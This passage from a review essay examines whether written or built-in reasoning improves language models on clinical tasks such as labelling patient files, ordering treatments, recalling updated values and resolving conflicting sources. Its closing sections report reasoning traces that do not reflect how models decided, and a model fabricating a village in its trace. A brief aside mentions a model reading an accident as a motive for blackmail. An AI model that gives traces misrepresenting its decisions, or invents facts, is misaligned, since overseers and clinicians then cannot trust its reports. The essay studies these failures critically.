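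Finally, they had OpenAI's o3 look for errors in the traces of four models on three tasks, two on diagnosis and one on predicting death. The table shows the percentage of traces with each kind of error, next to the points each model lost over all 87 tasks.

| Model | Unsupported or false claim | Omitted an important fact | Incomplete reasoning | Points lost overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.7 | 1.7 | 0.2 | 3.5 |
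| Qwen2.5-72B | 23.1 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 25.4 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| Me-LLaMA-70B | 27.5 | 87.8 | 96.8 | 3.0 |

A clinical expert checked a random sample of 200 and agreed with at least 97% of the errors o3 flagged. The check supports the flagged errors but doesn't show how many o3 missed. The expert also noticed models treating past conditions as current, which the next section covers.

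GPT-4o made the fewest false claims in its traces but had the largest loss, the opposite of what we would expect if false claims were the main reason for the losses. This doesn't rule out that explanation, because the error rates come from three tasks and the losses from 87. But Me-LLaMA left its reasoning incomplete in nearly every trace and still lost no more than Llama did, which suggests that something other than the quality of the reasoning contributed to the losses.

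### What a single average hides

The mix of tasks is one candidate. Reasoning has an obvious role in deciding whether a patient has tuberculosis, but much less of one in finding every name in a note. Yet each task counts equally in the average. *BRIDGE* tabulates scores by type of task for direct answers only, and shows the step-by-step ones as bars in a chart for 12 models. The overall averages alone can't rule out a gain on labelling. Suppose 40% of the tasks were labelling tasks and GPT-4o gained 1 point on them while losing 6.5 on the rest. Its average would change by 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 6.5 = −3.5, exactly the loss that Wu and colleagues observed. (These shares are invented.)

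The format of the replies might also explain the lower scores with step-by-step prompts. When a program could not read a label, the researchers substituted a random one, and they treated unreadable replies to extraction and writing tasks as empty. Suppose a model reaches the right answer on 80% of yes-or-no records under either prompt, but one in ten of its step-by-step replies has no readable label. Half of the random substitutes will be right, so its score becomes 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 50 = 77%. The model appears to lose 3 points, about as much as GPT-4o did, although its answers are equally accurate under both prompts.

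This clearly happened to some models, though it is hard to say how often. For their analysis of concepts, Wu and colleagues kept only models whose step-by-step replies were readable more than 90% of the time. *BRIDGE* also reports that several small and medical models often failed to follow the format. BioMistral scored about half as high with step-by-step reasoning as with direct answers, which could easily reflect this kind of failure.

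About a third of the 95 models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had built-in reasoning, so they could reason before answering even when the prompt prohibited an explanation. Their losses show the effect of asking for a written analysis on top of that reasoning, and are weak evidence of whether a direct answer would have been better. GPT-4o's loss is stronger evidence because it has no built-in reasoning.

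### The same models with built-in reasoning on and off

The Qwen3 family provides a more useful comparison because eight of its models, released in April 2025, let the user switch built-in reasoning on or off. The table gives their overall scores from *BRIDGE*. The first column lists the models' sizes in billions of parameters, and the third gives results for prompts that also contained five solved examples.

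| Qwen3 model | Answer-only prompt, reasoning off → on | Five examples, reasoning off → on | Reasoning off, answer-only → step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 15.2 → 20.4 | 26.3 → 24.9 | 15.2 → 16.6 |
| 1.7B | 22.0 → 26.3 | 34.8 → 32.9 | 22.0 → 22.8 |
| 4B | 33.3 → 38.5 | 42.8 → 42.7 | 33.3 → 33.2 |
| 8B | 33.9 → 40.0 | 45.5 → 45.2 | 33.9 → 33.3 |
| 14B | 36.8 → 40.2 | 46.6 → 46.8 | 36.8 → 34.6 |
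| 30B | 36.2 → 40.9 | 47.4 → 47.0 | 36.2 → 36.9 |
| 32B | 39.3 → 41.0 | 48.9 → 47.4 | 39.3 → 32.8 |
| 235B | 39.2 → 41.6 | 48.7 → 48.1 | 39.2 → 38.0 |

With the answer-only prompt, built-in reasoning raised every model's score, by 4.1 points on average. The step-by-step prompt, given to the same models with built-in reasoning off, lowered their average score by 1.0 points.

Most of that loss comes from the 32B model, which dropped 6.5 points. With built-in reasoning on, the step-by-step prompt lowered its score by the same 6.5 points (41.0 to 34.5). Poor step-by-step thinking should have hurt the model less if it had already reasoned, so the identical loss looks more like the result of a formatting problem. Without the 32B model, the average loss from the prompt is only 0.2 points. Six of the 13 models in the whole study that gained from the step-by-step prompt were Qwen3 models without built-in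 reasoning.

For these models, *BRIDGE* reports results by task type, all with the answer-only prompt. The next table shows three of the model sizes, again with built-in reasoning off and then on.

| Type of task | 8B | 32B | 235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling a text | 61.7 → 67.4 | 65.5 → 67.9 | 66.8 → 68.4 |
| Finding medical terms and names | 26.1 → 38.6 | 36.2 → 40.8 | 36.6 → 42.5 |
| Finding events and their details | 15.5 → 23.9 | 23.0 → 24.8 | 21.3 → 24.9 |
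| Judging whether one text implies another | 81.1 → 81.3 | 86.5 → 85.4 | 83.8 → 85.3 |
| Assigning standard codes | 1.8 → 4.9 | 5.0 → 5.8 | 4.2 → 7.1 |
| Rating how similar two texts are | 46.0 → 39.9 | 44.6 → 40.2 | 46.9 → 37.9 |
| Answering questions | 17.9 → 15.8 | 17.8 → 15.8 | 16.5 → 15.1 |
| Summarising | 31.2 → 30.6 | 30.8 → 30.5 | 31.9 → 31.4 |

Labelling is the task type closest to the question about the patient file, and built-in reasoning helped with it at all eight sizes. The smallest model gained 12.3 points and the largest 1.6, so the gain may be small for today's much stronger models. Surprisingly, extraction gained more than labelling at these three sizes, though it seems to need little inference. Built-in reasoning can also hurt, as the losses on similarity ratings show.

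Giving the models five solved examples raised the scores of 91 of the 95, often by far more than any kind of reasoning changed them. GPT-4o, for instance, went from 44.2 to 52.6. Built-in reasoning no longer gave the Qwen3 models an advantage once they had examples. The examples show which details to extract, where one label ends and the next begins, and how to write the answer. A model without examples has to work these out from the instructions, and built-in reasoning may have helped mainly with that. If so, it would help less in a hospital that gives its model a few solved cases.

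Training probably matters too. Developers reward reasoning models for traces that end in correct answers, while a model like Llama-3.3-70B only produces text that resembles an analysis when a prompt asks for one. The built-in trace is also separate from the reply, so a scorer can read the label without searching through an analysis. Wu and colleagues tested a generic request for visible reasoning. Their result is a good reason not to add one to a clinical prompt by default, but it is much weaker evidence against reasoning in general.

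### Trial reports and a doctor's wrong diagnosis

Step-by-step prompting did much better on reports of clinical trials. In *Dissecting Clinical Reasoning in Language Models*, Jullien, Valentino and colleagues (2025) showed models one section of a report and asked whether it supported or contradicted a statement. GPT-4o-mini's F1 score rose from 0.643 with direct answers to 0.80 with step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step prompting also had the highest average score of the study's five kinds of prompt across the models, most of which were very small.

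One of their items shows how written steps might help. The statement is that every patient in one group receives more of a drug than any patient in another. The report gives doses of 0.04 mg and 0.01 mg per kilogram of body weight. If the lightest patient in the first group weighs 40 kg, the dose there is at least 1.6 mg. If the heaviest patient in the second weighs 150 kg, the dose there is at most 1.5 mg, so the statement holds. A model that answers directly has to work this out without writing down either dose.

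The dataset also counts a statement as contradicted if the report lacks the evidence one would expect for it. This convention suits a trial report, which is supposed to describe the whole trial, but it would not suit a patient's notes.

A second study, *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, 2025), includes a task that resembles the patient file more closely. Each item lists clinical findings and adds that a doctor has made a diagnosis on inadequate evidence. The model must decide whether the text supports, contradicts or leaves open a statement about the patient's illness. In this form, the patient file would describe the negative culture, add that a doctor had diagnosed tuberculosis from an old note, and ask about the statement "The patient has tuberculosis". The benchmark's answer would be "contradiction".

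Averaged over six models, accuracy on this task was 25% with direct answers and 24% with step-by-step answers, below the 33% expected from random guessing among three labels. With step-by-step answers, GPT-4o gained 6 points, GPT-4o-mini lost 7 and Llama 3.2 3B lost 6. The other three models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1), which have built-in reasoning, changed by at most one point. When the researchers asked explicitly whether the findings supported the doctor's diagnosis, those three and GPT-4o were right at least 98% of the time. Jullien and colleagues conclude that models have the relevant medical knowledge but fail to apply it, and tend to accept the doctor's judgment.

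The labels may account for some of these failures. In an example from the same paper's task on cause and effect, 40% of wounds healed after a treatment, but there was no comparison group. The statement to be judged is that the treatment speeds healing. The template's answer for these items is "contradiction", but the paper praises a model for answering "neutral", which is surely more sensible. If the scorer followed the template, it marked careful answers as wrong. The same could have happened with the doubtful diagnoses, since a finding such as a negative culture can undermine a diagnosis without excluding it. With only ten items per task, a few debatable labels would change the scores a lot, although they affect both kinds of prompt.

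### Tests on newer models

The study closest to a repeat on a more recent model is much smaller. Basu (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 301 questions that clinicians wrote about real patients' records. The model answered 24.6% correctly without built-in reasoning and 26.6% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A third prompt, which laid out four reasoning steps, lowered accuracy to 19.3%.

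Basu also sorted the questions by the number of steps they required, expecting reasoning to help most with the longest chains, as the theory of written steps would suggest. Built-in reasoning added 3.6 points on questions about a single fact, subtracted 2.4 on three-step questions, and added 2.0 on those that needed at least four pieces of the record. These results show no sign of the expected pattern, though the groups are too small to exclude a modest trend.

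However, Basu cut every record to 8,000 characters, about 2,000 tokens, although Claude could have read a hundred times as much. Many answers may have been in the missing text. Basu's main check for this relied on overlapping words, which is weak evidence that an extract contains the answer. Better evidence that the cuts didn't matter is that accuracy did not rise when Claude received extracts four times as long, but even those may leave out most of a long record.

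Missing text would also change how to interpret the four-step prompt's low score. That prompt reduced unsupported claims from 9.6% of replies to 0.3%, while replies that left out the answer or declined to give one rose from 58.8% to 76.1%. If the answer was not in the extract, declining was correct, but the scorer still counted it as an error. A hospital might reasonably prefer this prompt despite its lower accuracy.

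Claude also seems to have reasoned very little. Depending on the question type, its traces averaged between 70 and 136 tokens out of the 3,000 allowed. Basu estimated these figures from the text that Anthropic returned, so if that text was a summary, the real traces were longer. Either way, the experiment provides little evidence about what sustained reasoning over a complete record would achieve.

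Other studies from 2026 mostly confirm that step-by-step prompting is unreliable in medicine. On questions about discharge summaries, *Med-HEAL* (2026) found modest gains for the stronger models and slight losses in some other cases. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) tested MedGemma, a medical model, on 4,183 medical questions and, unlike most studies, reported the changes in both directions. Step-by-step prompting corrected 512 wrong answers but made 750 right answers wrong, lowering accuracy by 5.7 percentage points. In one case, the model correctly identified organophosphate poisoning and named atropine as the antidote, then continued reasoning and chose neostigmine, which would have made the patient worse.

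Some of these traces may have little to do with the answer. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) tested 11 models on medical questions and found that step-by-step prompting did not beat direct answers. When the researchers changed a clinical detail in a question, the new detail appeared in the trace in only 10.5% of cases. When they corrupted the traces, accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that a trace can look sound to a doctor without improving the label.

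The most recent figures again come from switching built-in reasoning on and off. In the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), turning reasoning on raised the score of Google's Gemma 4 31B by 0.85 points on one set of health conversations and 4.05 points on another. The developers then trained two medical versions of the model, one that reasons and one that doesn't. The reasoning version scored 9.61 and 8.98 points higher than the other on the same two sets. Training had improved both versions, but the reasoning version had improved more.

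## Treatment histories: evidence that changes over time

A treatment history consists largely of statements that were true when written. A patient may breathe through a mask on Monday, through a tube by Wednesday and unaided on Saturday, and these entries conflict only if the reader loses track of the dates. The clinical expert who checked reasoning traces in the 95-model hospital study noticed that models made this mistake, treating past conditions as current. Several other experiments test for it more directly, but few compare step-by-step reasoning with answers given without any reasoning.

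### When order decides the label

Pungitore, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Language Models are Prone to Reasoning Errors for Complex Computational Phenotyping*, asked three small models to sort intensive-care stays into eight classes by the breathing support the patient received. Invasive ventilation pushes air through a tube in the windpipe, noninvasive ventilation pushes it through a mask, and high-flow support delivers oxygen through the nose. Three classes cover stays with one kind of support, four cover stays with two kinds in a particular order, and one covers stays with none.

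A patient who goes from a mask to a breathing tube belongs in the class "noninvasive failure" because the mask did not give enough support. A patient who goes from a breathing tube to a mask belongs in "invasive to noninvasive" and is probably recovering. Both records mention the same two treatments, so a model can't tell the two classes apart by counting mentions.

*SHREC* (2025), an earlier paper by the same group, set out the rules. Invasive ventilation requires at least two records of it and at least one record of a relevant drug, such as a continuous sedative. Noninvasive ventilation requires at least two records and no record of high-flow support. High-flow support requires a stay to meet the noninvasive criteria and also have a high-flow record. No stay can satisfy that last rule as written, because a high-flow record breaks the noninvasive criteria. The rule was presumably meant to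 require two records of support plus a high-flow record. One published trace restates it in much the same words, so a model that followed its instructions literally could have had trouble applying it.

### What the event lists leave out

The models received numbered lists of events, not doctors' notes. The researchers had assembled these lists from database tables. In a published example, the second of 20 entries records a tube in the patient's mouth, and most of the others are ventilator settings and sedatives. Evidence is much easier to find in a list like this than in prose, so the study mainly tests whether models can interpret the entries and put the treatments in order.

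The lists also omit some information needed to determine the order. Each distinct entry appears only once, at its first occurrence, with no date or time. Suppose doctors put a tube in on Monday, switch the patient to a mask on Tuesday and put a tube back in on Wednesday. Under the *SHREC* rules, mask records between records of invasive ventilation don't count, so the correct label is "invasive only". But if Wednesday's entries repeat Monday's, they disappear from the list, which then shows a tube followed by a mask. A model that read this list perfectly would answer "invasive to noninvasive" and be marked wrong. The official labels came from an older program that had access to the times, so better reasoning could not fix these errors.

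### No questions, four questions or eight

Pungitore and colleagues tested Mistral Small, Phi-4 and a version of DeepSeek-R1 that its developers made by training a Qwen model on R1's outputs. Only the DeepSeek model has built-in reasoning. They gave each model three prompts. One asked only for the final class, one added four guiding questions, and one added eight. The questions lead the model through the rules, for example by asking whether the record contains the required drugs and at least two signs of invasive ventilation.

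Mistral and Phi were most accurate with the eight-question prompt, while DeepSeek did about equally well with all three prompts. The researchers ran the test three times on 700 stays, 100 from each class except the rarest.

Only Mistral's result compares reasoning with a direct answer, because without guiding questions Mistral gave just the label, while Phi and DeepSeek still wrote out some reasoning. DeepSeek's flat results are what one would expect from a model that reasons regardless of the prompt. Mistral's gain is evidence for the eight-question prompt, but that prompt both made the model write out its reasoning and reminded it of the rule's conditions. As in the murder mysteries, the rule may have helped more than the reasoning.

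All three models had low accuracy, which the researchers attribute partly to using compressed versions of the models. Earlier tests had gone well for stays with one treatment and worse for stays with two, where the order matters. The balanced sample also overrepresents noninvasive failures, which were only 1,466 of the 159,701 stays in the full database. A model that found 80% of them and wrongly gave that label to 1% of the other stays would flag 1,173 real failures and 1,582 false ones.

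### Ventilator settings and wrong hints

A common error was to treat any mention of a ventilator or its settings as proof that the patient had a breathing tube, although ventilators can also be used with masks. This error can also change the apparent order of treatments. If a patient starts on a mask and the model reads the mask's pressure settings as signs of a tube, invasive ventilation appears to have come first, and the treatment history no longer shows that the mask failed.

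In one trace, Mistral chose the correct label, but part of its argument was wrong. It needed two records of invasive ventilation and cited one entry for a tube in the mouth and another that read only "mechanical ventilation", which could have referred to a mask. The entry right after these two recorded that staff had not tried removing the tube that day, which would have been sound evidence.

Two reviewers read the traces for illogical steps, mistakes that the model later corrected without saying so, and unjustified shortcuts. They found errors in all three models' traces, especially on stays with two treatments. Mistral made the fewest illogical statements, and DeepSeek most often corrected itself silently. The error counts are rough because the reviewers generally agreed poorly on which responses contained errors, even though they had helped define the categories. In the Mistral trace,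 for example, one reader might see the use of the vague entry as an error, and another might see it as a reasonable inference from the rest of the list. For Phi, errors were about as common with every prompt, although accuracy was highest with eight questions, so flaws in the trace were a poor guide to whether the label was right.

The researchers also added a misleading hint, a sentence suggesting a wrong class, and asked the model to say whether it used the suggestion. Accuracy was generally lowest with a hint. Mistral's accuracy changed the most, although its traces had looked the cleanest. Answers did not simply shift toward the suggested class, and Pungitore and colleagues could not explain the shifts. Examples had a more predictable effect, with models choosing the rarest class much more often when all three examples in the prompt came from it.

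### Dating a seizure

To decide whether a fact is still current, a reader needs to know when "now" is. Ojemann, Xie and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 2 13B, now a very old model, whether patients with epilepsy had been seizure-free for the past 12 months (*Zero-Shot Extraction of Seizure Outcomes from Clinical Notes Using Generative Pretrained Transformers*). It could answer yes, no or unclear. The table shows its median accuracy on 300 notes by specialists.

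| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One-word answer | 62% |
| Step by step | 50% |
| Rules for reading dates | 62% |
| Date of the note supplied in a simulated conversation | 74% |

Step-by-step prompting lowered accuracy by 12 points and took four times as long. The one-word prompt did no better than always giving the most common label, and step-by-step prompting did worse. Supplying the date produced the best result, and Llama's replies under that prompt were also longer than one word, so reasoning may have hurt accuracy mainly when the model had no clear date to reason from. The gain could also have come from the date alone, because the researchers did not test a one-word answer with the date supplied.

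The labels also used a different definition from the prompt. The annotators counted a patient as seizure-free if there had been no seizures since the last visit or within the past year, whichever period was shorter, while Llama's prompt asked about the past 12 months. If a patient had visits in January and May and a last seizure the previous November, the annotators would label the May note seizure-free, but the correct answer to the prompt would be "no", so a model that worked out the dates correctly would be marked wrong. BERT, a smaller model that the researchers trained on 700 labelled notes, could learn the annotators' definition from the labels, which may partly explain why it reached 84%.

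### Recalling the latest of many values

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested how models handle superseded evidence. One of their illustrations is a blood pressure of 120 on arrival, 128 ten minutes later and 125 at discharge, where the current value is 125. The main experiment was non-medical and unambiguous. The model read a stream of updates to 46 variables, in mixed order, and reported the last value of each. Each variable had between 3 and 400 values, all ordinary words.

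Accuracy fell by roughly the same amount each time the number of updates doubled. Most wrong answers were earlier values of the same variable, an effect psychologists call proactive interference. People show this effect too, but their accuracy levels off as old values accumulate, while the models' accuracy kept falling.

The length of the input does not explain the decline. When the stream stayed the same and only the number of variables in the question changed, Llama 4 Maverick was almost perfect on two variables and below 5% on 46. (Reporting 46 values is also a longer task than reporting two, which may account for some of the drop.)

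Built-in reasoning mostly did not help. Wang and Sun compared four reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts, and in three of the pairs the reasoning model did equally well or worse. DeepSeek-R1 did worse than DeepSeek-V3 once each variable had more than 12 updates. Reasoning improved results only for a Nemotron model, whose non-reasoning version was the weakest of the four. The reasoning models also ran out of output space, so their tests stopped at about 100 updates per variable. With 46 variables, that is about 4,600 entries, and copying them all into a reasoning trace would take a very long output.

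The models seemed to understand the task. When asked where the answers were, they correctly said at the end of the stream, but their accuracy did not improve. An instruction to forget a variable's earlier values mostly shifted the errors to the values just before the instruction. Inserting a fake exchange worked better. It consisted of a question about the earlier updates, an invented answer attributed to the model, and a new request containing the remaining updates. This made Gemini 2.0 Flash as accurate with 150 updates as it had been with 30 to 45. However, the method works by discarding the earlier updates, and a reader of a case file often needs earlier entries to judge whether the latest one is credible.

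These tests, which ended in May 2025, are much harder than most case files. The medium and large models made no errors when each variable had only three updates, and a patient's main diagnosis may not change more often than that. A month of intensive-care readings is closer to the test, but an ordinary program can pick the latest reading from a table.

*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) found that in all 39 models, earlier values disrupted recall of later ones more than the other way around. People usually show the opposite pattern. A model may therefore be more reliable about a patient's first diagnosis than about the current one. More than 97% of the wrong answers showed no sign of uncertainty.

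### The model's own earlier estimate

An old value can also come from the model, if a hospital puts the model's previous assessment into the next prompt. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment as patient evidence* (Zeng and Zhang, 2026) tested this on the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients, half of whom later needed invasive ventilation. At several points in each stay, Qwen3-8B estimated the risk that the patient would need invasive ventilation within 24 hours, once from the current data alone and once with its previous estimate added to the prompt.

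Seeing the previous estimate made the new one less accurate in 46% of cases and more accurate in 30%. The average error grew by 3.6 percentage points. All eight models in the study got worse on average, though some by less than a point. Qwen3-8B could barely predict the outcome in the first place. Given one patient who would need ventilation and one who wouldn't, it would rate the first as riskier about 54.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

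Zeng and Zhang then replaced the previous estimate with an invented number and left the current data unchanged. Raising that number from 10% to 90% raised the model's new estimate by 26 points on average, compared with the 80 points expected if the model had copied the number. Some movement is reasonable, because a genuine earlier estimate could reflect information missing from the current data, and the model could not detect that this one was invented. The movement becomes harmful when the earlier estimate was little better than a guess.

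The model also responded more to evidence of worsening than to evidence of improvement. Strong signs of worsening breathing raised its estimate by 45 points, while equally strong signs of improvement lowered it by 26. Zeng and Zhang adjusted for the fact that low estimates have less room to fall, and the imbalance remained for moderate and strong evidence. In the patient file, a model with the same tendency would give too little weight to the negative culture. Prompting the model to consider the evidence first, or to avoid anchoring on its earlier estimate, did not make its updates reliable.

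### How far one new fact should move a judgement

Medical schools test this skill with the script concordance test. The examinee reads a short case and a possible diagnosis, then learns one new fact and rates how it changes the likelihood of the diagnosis, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). If the case were the patient file and the diagnosis tuberculosis, a negative culture might get −1 or −2, and a visit for knee pain should get 0. Examiners compare the ratings with those of a panel of experts.

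McCoy and colleagues (2025) gave 750 such questions to ten language models and compared the models' scores with those of 1,070 medical students, 193 resident physicians and 300 attending physicians. PcMed Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, a summary of the study for clinicians, lists five of the scores.

| Model | Built-in reasoning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | yes | 67.8% |
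| GPT-4o | no | 63.9% |
| o1-preview | yes | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | yes | 52.1% |

The reasoning models matched or beat students on several of the exams but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, an earlier version of the study, called it surprising that o1-preview did worse than GPT-4o, since o1-preview usually did better on medical benchmarks.

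PcMed Project suggests that training models to explain themselves step by step may make them less flexible when the evidence is uncertain. The scores alone are weak support for this, because a reasoning model scored highest and the models differ in many ways besides whether they reason. The pattern of ratings is more informative. Reasoning models chose the extreme ratings too often, and models in general failed to recognise when a new fact should change nothing. A reasoning trace may encourage these errors by giving the model room to connect almost any fact to the diagnosis, much as a Kimi model interpreted an accident with cleaning fluid as a motive for blackmail. But nobody has tested that explanation on these questions.

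Doctors also disagree about the ratings. *ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) built a similar test from 194 real emergency cases, with new facts arriving in sequence. Two emergency physicians chose exactly the same rating only 52.6% of the time, and a third settled their disagreements. A model that differs from one doctor by a single step may therefore still agree with another, so *ER-Reason* scored answers by how far apart they were. Confusing +2 with +1 is penalized a quarter as much as confusing +2 with −2.

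### Facts that change across a whole screenplay

*STAGE* (2026) tests models on complete stories rather than medical records. Its 151 film screenplays average about 30,000 words, and models must keep an up-to-date account of each character's goals, knowledge and relationships. At each checkpoint, the model sees the latest scenes and an account of the character's previous state. Depending on the condition, that account is either the benchmark's reviewed version or the one the model wrote at the previous checkpoint.

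The next table shows how much of the character's current state each model's account covered. The last column gives the share of each model's claims about that state that were false or out of date when the model worked from its own earlier account.

| Model | Coverage, reviewed account → own account | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74.5% → 72.1% | 0.45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.2% → 65.4% | 0.38% |
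| Qwen3-8B | 48.2% → 36.5% | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.1% → 29.4% | 4.9% |

All eight models in the benchmark covered fewer facts when they worked from their own accounts, although the strongest lost little. They mostly left facts out rather than stating false ones, which *STAGE* calls "silent forgetting". In the streams of updates, models often gave an old value as the current one. The format may explain the difference, because a model writing a free account can skip a fact it has lost, while a model that has to report a value will usually produce one. Labelling a case file is more like reporting a value, because the model would still have to answer yes or no even if a running summary of the patient file had dropped the negative culture.

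A second task asks questions that require connecting several scenes. Even when the search system supplied every scene needed for the answer, the models were wrong 27% to 30% of the time. On questions about timing, they were right only 45% to 49% of the time. These experiments varied the text the models received and did not compare step-by-step reasoning with direct answers, so they don't show whether reasoning would have helped the models put the scenes in order.

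## Sources that contradict each other

In a treatment history, a reader can often tell which entry is current by putting the entries in order. This may not work when separate sources conflict, as when an encyclopedia article contradicts a database or a document contradicts what the model learned in training. Most experiments on these conflicts use short factual questions with a page or two of evidence, so they mainly test how a model chooses between sources once it has found both. A model reading a long case file has to find the conflicting evidence before it can choose. It also has to rely on the file for every fact about the patient, whereas training may already have taught it the answer to a short factual question, such as where a president died.

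### A passage against a database entry

*Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ConflictQA, a benchmark in which passages of prose conflict with entries in a knowledge graph. A knowledge graph is a database that stores each fact as a triple of a subject, a relation and an object.

One benchmark question asks in which city the person who said "The sky is no longer the limit" died. A passage attributes the line to Richard Nixon, and a database triple correctly gives his place of death as New York City. But a passage about Los Angeles, which GPT-4o wrote for the benchmark, falsely gives that city instead. This is a text conflict. In a triple conflict, the text would correctly give New York and the triple would give Los Angeles. The benchmark has 802 questions that either the text or the triples could answer alone and 430 that, like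 this one, require both.

All 12 models did much worse when the sources conflicted than on the same questions without a conflict, even though the prompt warned that the evidence might be inconsistent. When the models answered directly, false triples lowered most models' scores more than false prose did. On questions that either source could answer, GPT-5.1's F1 score fell from 90 to 47 when the triples were false and to 68 when the prose was false.

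When the triples were false, step-by-step prompting raised the exact-match scores of 11 of the 12 models and slightly lowered o3-mini's. When the prose was false, the prompting helped GPT-5.1 and the models with built-in reasoning, but weaker models such as Qwen3-8B and Open-Mistral-7B made more errors with it.

Some of these gains may come from committing to one answer rather than from judging the sources better. GPT-4o's direct answer to the Nixon question was "Los Angeles, New York City". That reply has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 score of 0.67 but an exact-match score of zero. On such questions, a reasoning trace that ended by choosing one source at random would raise the average exact-match score to 0.5. GPT-4o seems to have given double answers often. Its F1 score was 3 points above its exact-match score when the sources agreed, and 22 points above it when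 the triples were false. If all its partly correct replies listed both answers, they made up about a third of the total.

The table compares DeepSeek-V3.2's exact-match scores, in percent, with built-in reasoning off and on. Both settings use the direct prompt.

| Sources needed | False source | Reasoning off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Either one | none | 86.4 → 79.3 |
| Either one | triples | 30.3 → 33.2 |
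| Either one | prose | 53.4 → 40.2 |
| Both | triples | 26.7 → 37.0 |
| Both | prose | 51.9 → 39.3 |

Reasoning raised scores when the prose was right and lowered them when the prose was wrong. If each source were false equally often, reasoning would lower the average score by about 5 points on the simpler questions and 1 point on the others. The model also lost 7 points on simpler questions with no conflict, so part of its loss on simpler questions probably has another cause, such as answers worded differently from the reference.

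### Does detail win the argument?

Zhao and colleagues base their explanation of the shift on the reasoning traces, where models often justified their choice by citing the "detailed context provided in the text". When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about Nixon, it named only Los Angeles, on the grounds that the passage was detailed and specifically mentioned his death there.

A growing preference for prose would explain why the weaker models gained when the triples were false and lost when the prose was false. It can't explain why stronger models gained even when the prose was false. They may have recalled the right answer while reasoning, or they may just have stopped listing both answers.

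The benchmark's passages also differ from its triples in length and format as well as in amount of detail, so a fairer test would put the same false fact into prose of different lengths. The evidence for the explanation comes from the models' stated reasons, which may not have determined their answers.

Even if the explanation is right, preferring detail is sometimes correct. In the patient file, a model with this preference would choose the note that reports a negative culture over the one that only lists "tuberculosis". Hospital records often pair narrative notes with coded diagnoses, and either can be wrong. A real file may show who examined the patient and who copied an old entry, but ConflictQA has no such signs of reliability because its false versions imitate the true ones.

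Zhao and colleagues tried to remove the preference with a two-stage prompt. The model first lists every plausible answer with a short explanation that doesn't mention its source, then chooses among them. On the simpler questions, this raised GPT-4o's exact-match score from 33% to 43% when the triples were false, but lowered it from 47% to 42% when the prose was false. For four of the six models they report, the scores in these two cases differed by at most 1.3 points. We would expect this if the prompt removed a preference between the sources without helping the models work out which was right.

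The order of the sources can also change the answer. *When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) tested six small open models on 920 yes-or-no health questions, each with two web pages that disagreed. The researchers compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word, so the models could not write any reasoning. Average accuracy was 82.5% with the correct page first and 71.4% with it second. Swapping the pages changed between 11% and 25% of each model's answers. With no pages, the models were right 82.4% of the time, so on average the conflicting pages made almost no difference when the correct one came first and lowered accuracy when it came second.

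Reasoning may reduce this sensitivity to order. In ConflictQA, evidence order changed the F1 scores of the three reasoning models by at most about 5 points, compared with 20 points for Qwen3-8B. But it also changed the scores of GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, both without built-in reasoning, by less than 5 points, so model strength may explain more of the difference than reasoning does.

### Similar traces, opposite answers

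*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) studies how models settle conflicts, using 200 factual questions, half about famous subjects and half about obscure ones. It tests eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with built-in reasoning on and off.

Each question came with a document that gave a wrong answer. In the main test, the model received its earlier answer and then the document, which contradicted it. It had to reason step by step, rate its confidence from 1 to 5, and answer again. The study counts this test as two conditions, one for famous subjects and one for obscure ones. In the third condition, the model had to answer only from the document. In the fourth, it had to rely on its own knowledge and was warned that the document might contain errors.

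In 71 cases on obscure questions, a model followed the document in either the main test or the own-knowledge condition and rejected it in the other. Jeripity Venkata used a program to score how similar in meaning the two traces in each case were, with 1 as the maximum. These pairs averaged 0.784, only slightly below the 0.817 for pairs that reached the same answer. Traces on unrelated questions averaged 0.140.

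Claude answered a question about Tsutomu Seki's occupation twice, each time with a document that wrongly described him as a politician. Both times, Claude wrote that he was a Japanese astronomer who co-discovered Comet Ikeya-Seki and taught guitar, but it accepted "politician" in one reply and rejected it in the other. The two traces had a similarity of 0.916.

Jeripity Venkata concludes that a trace mostly displays what the model knows and that the argument in it is a poor guide to how the model decided. The traces do seem to be mostly recitation, but the similarity scores are weaker evidence that the traces hide the reason for the decision. Before comparing the traces, the program removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge", where a model would state which source it trusted. Even the remaining text differs in an important way in the Seki example. In one trace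 the model suggests that there may be another Tsutomu Seki who is a politician, while in the other it says that the claim doesn't match what it knows. The instructions also differed between the two replies, so two perfectly faithful traces could recite the same facts and still reach opposite answers.

The same applies to the patient file. Two traces could both list the suspicion, the negative culture and the copied diagnosis, then give opposite labels. They would score as nearly identical on a similarity measure, although a doctor could tell them apart by the one sentence on why one note outweighs another.

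However, a model can make up what that sentence says. When a document placed The Hague in Douglas County, Llama 4 Maverick wrote that it had found a village of that name in Douglas County, Nebraska, but no such village exists. Outright contradictions between trace and answer were much rarer. A search of 2,263 replies that followed the document found only one whose trace concluded the document was wrong.

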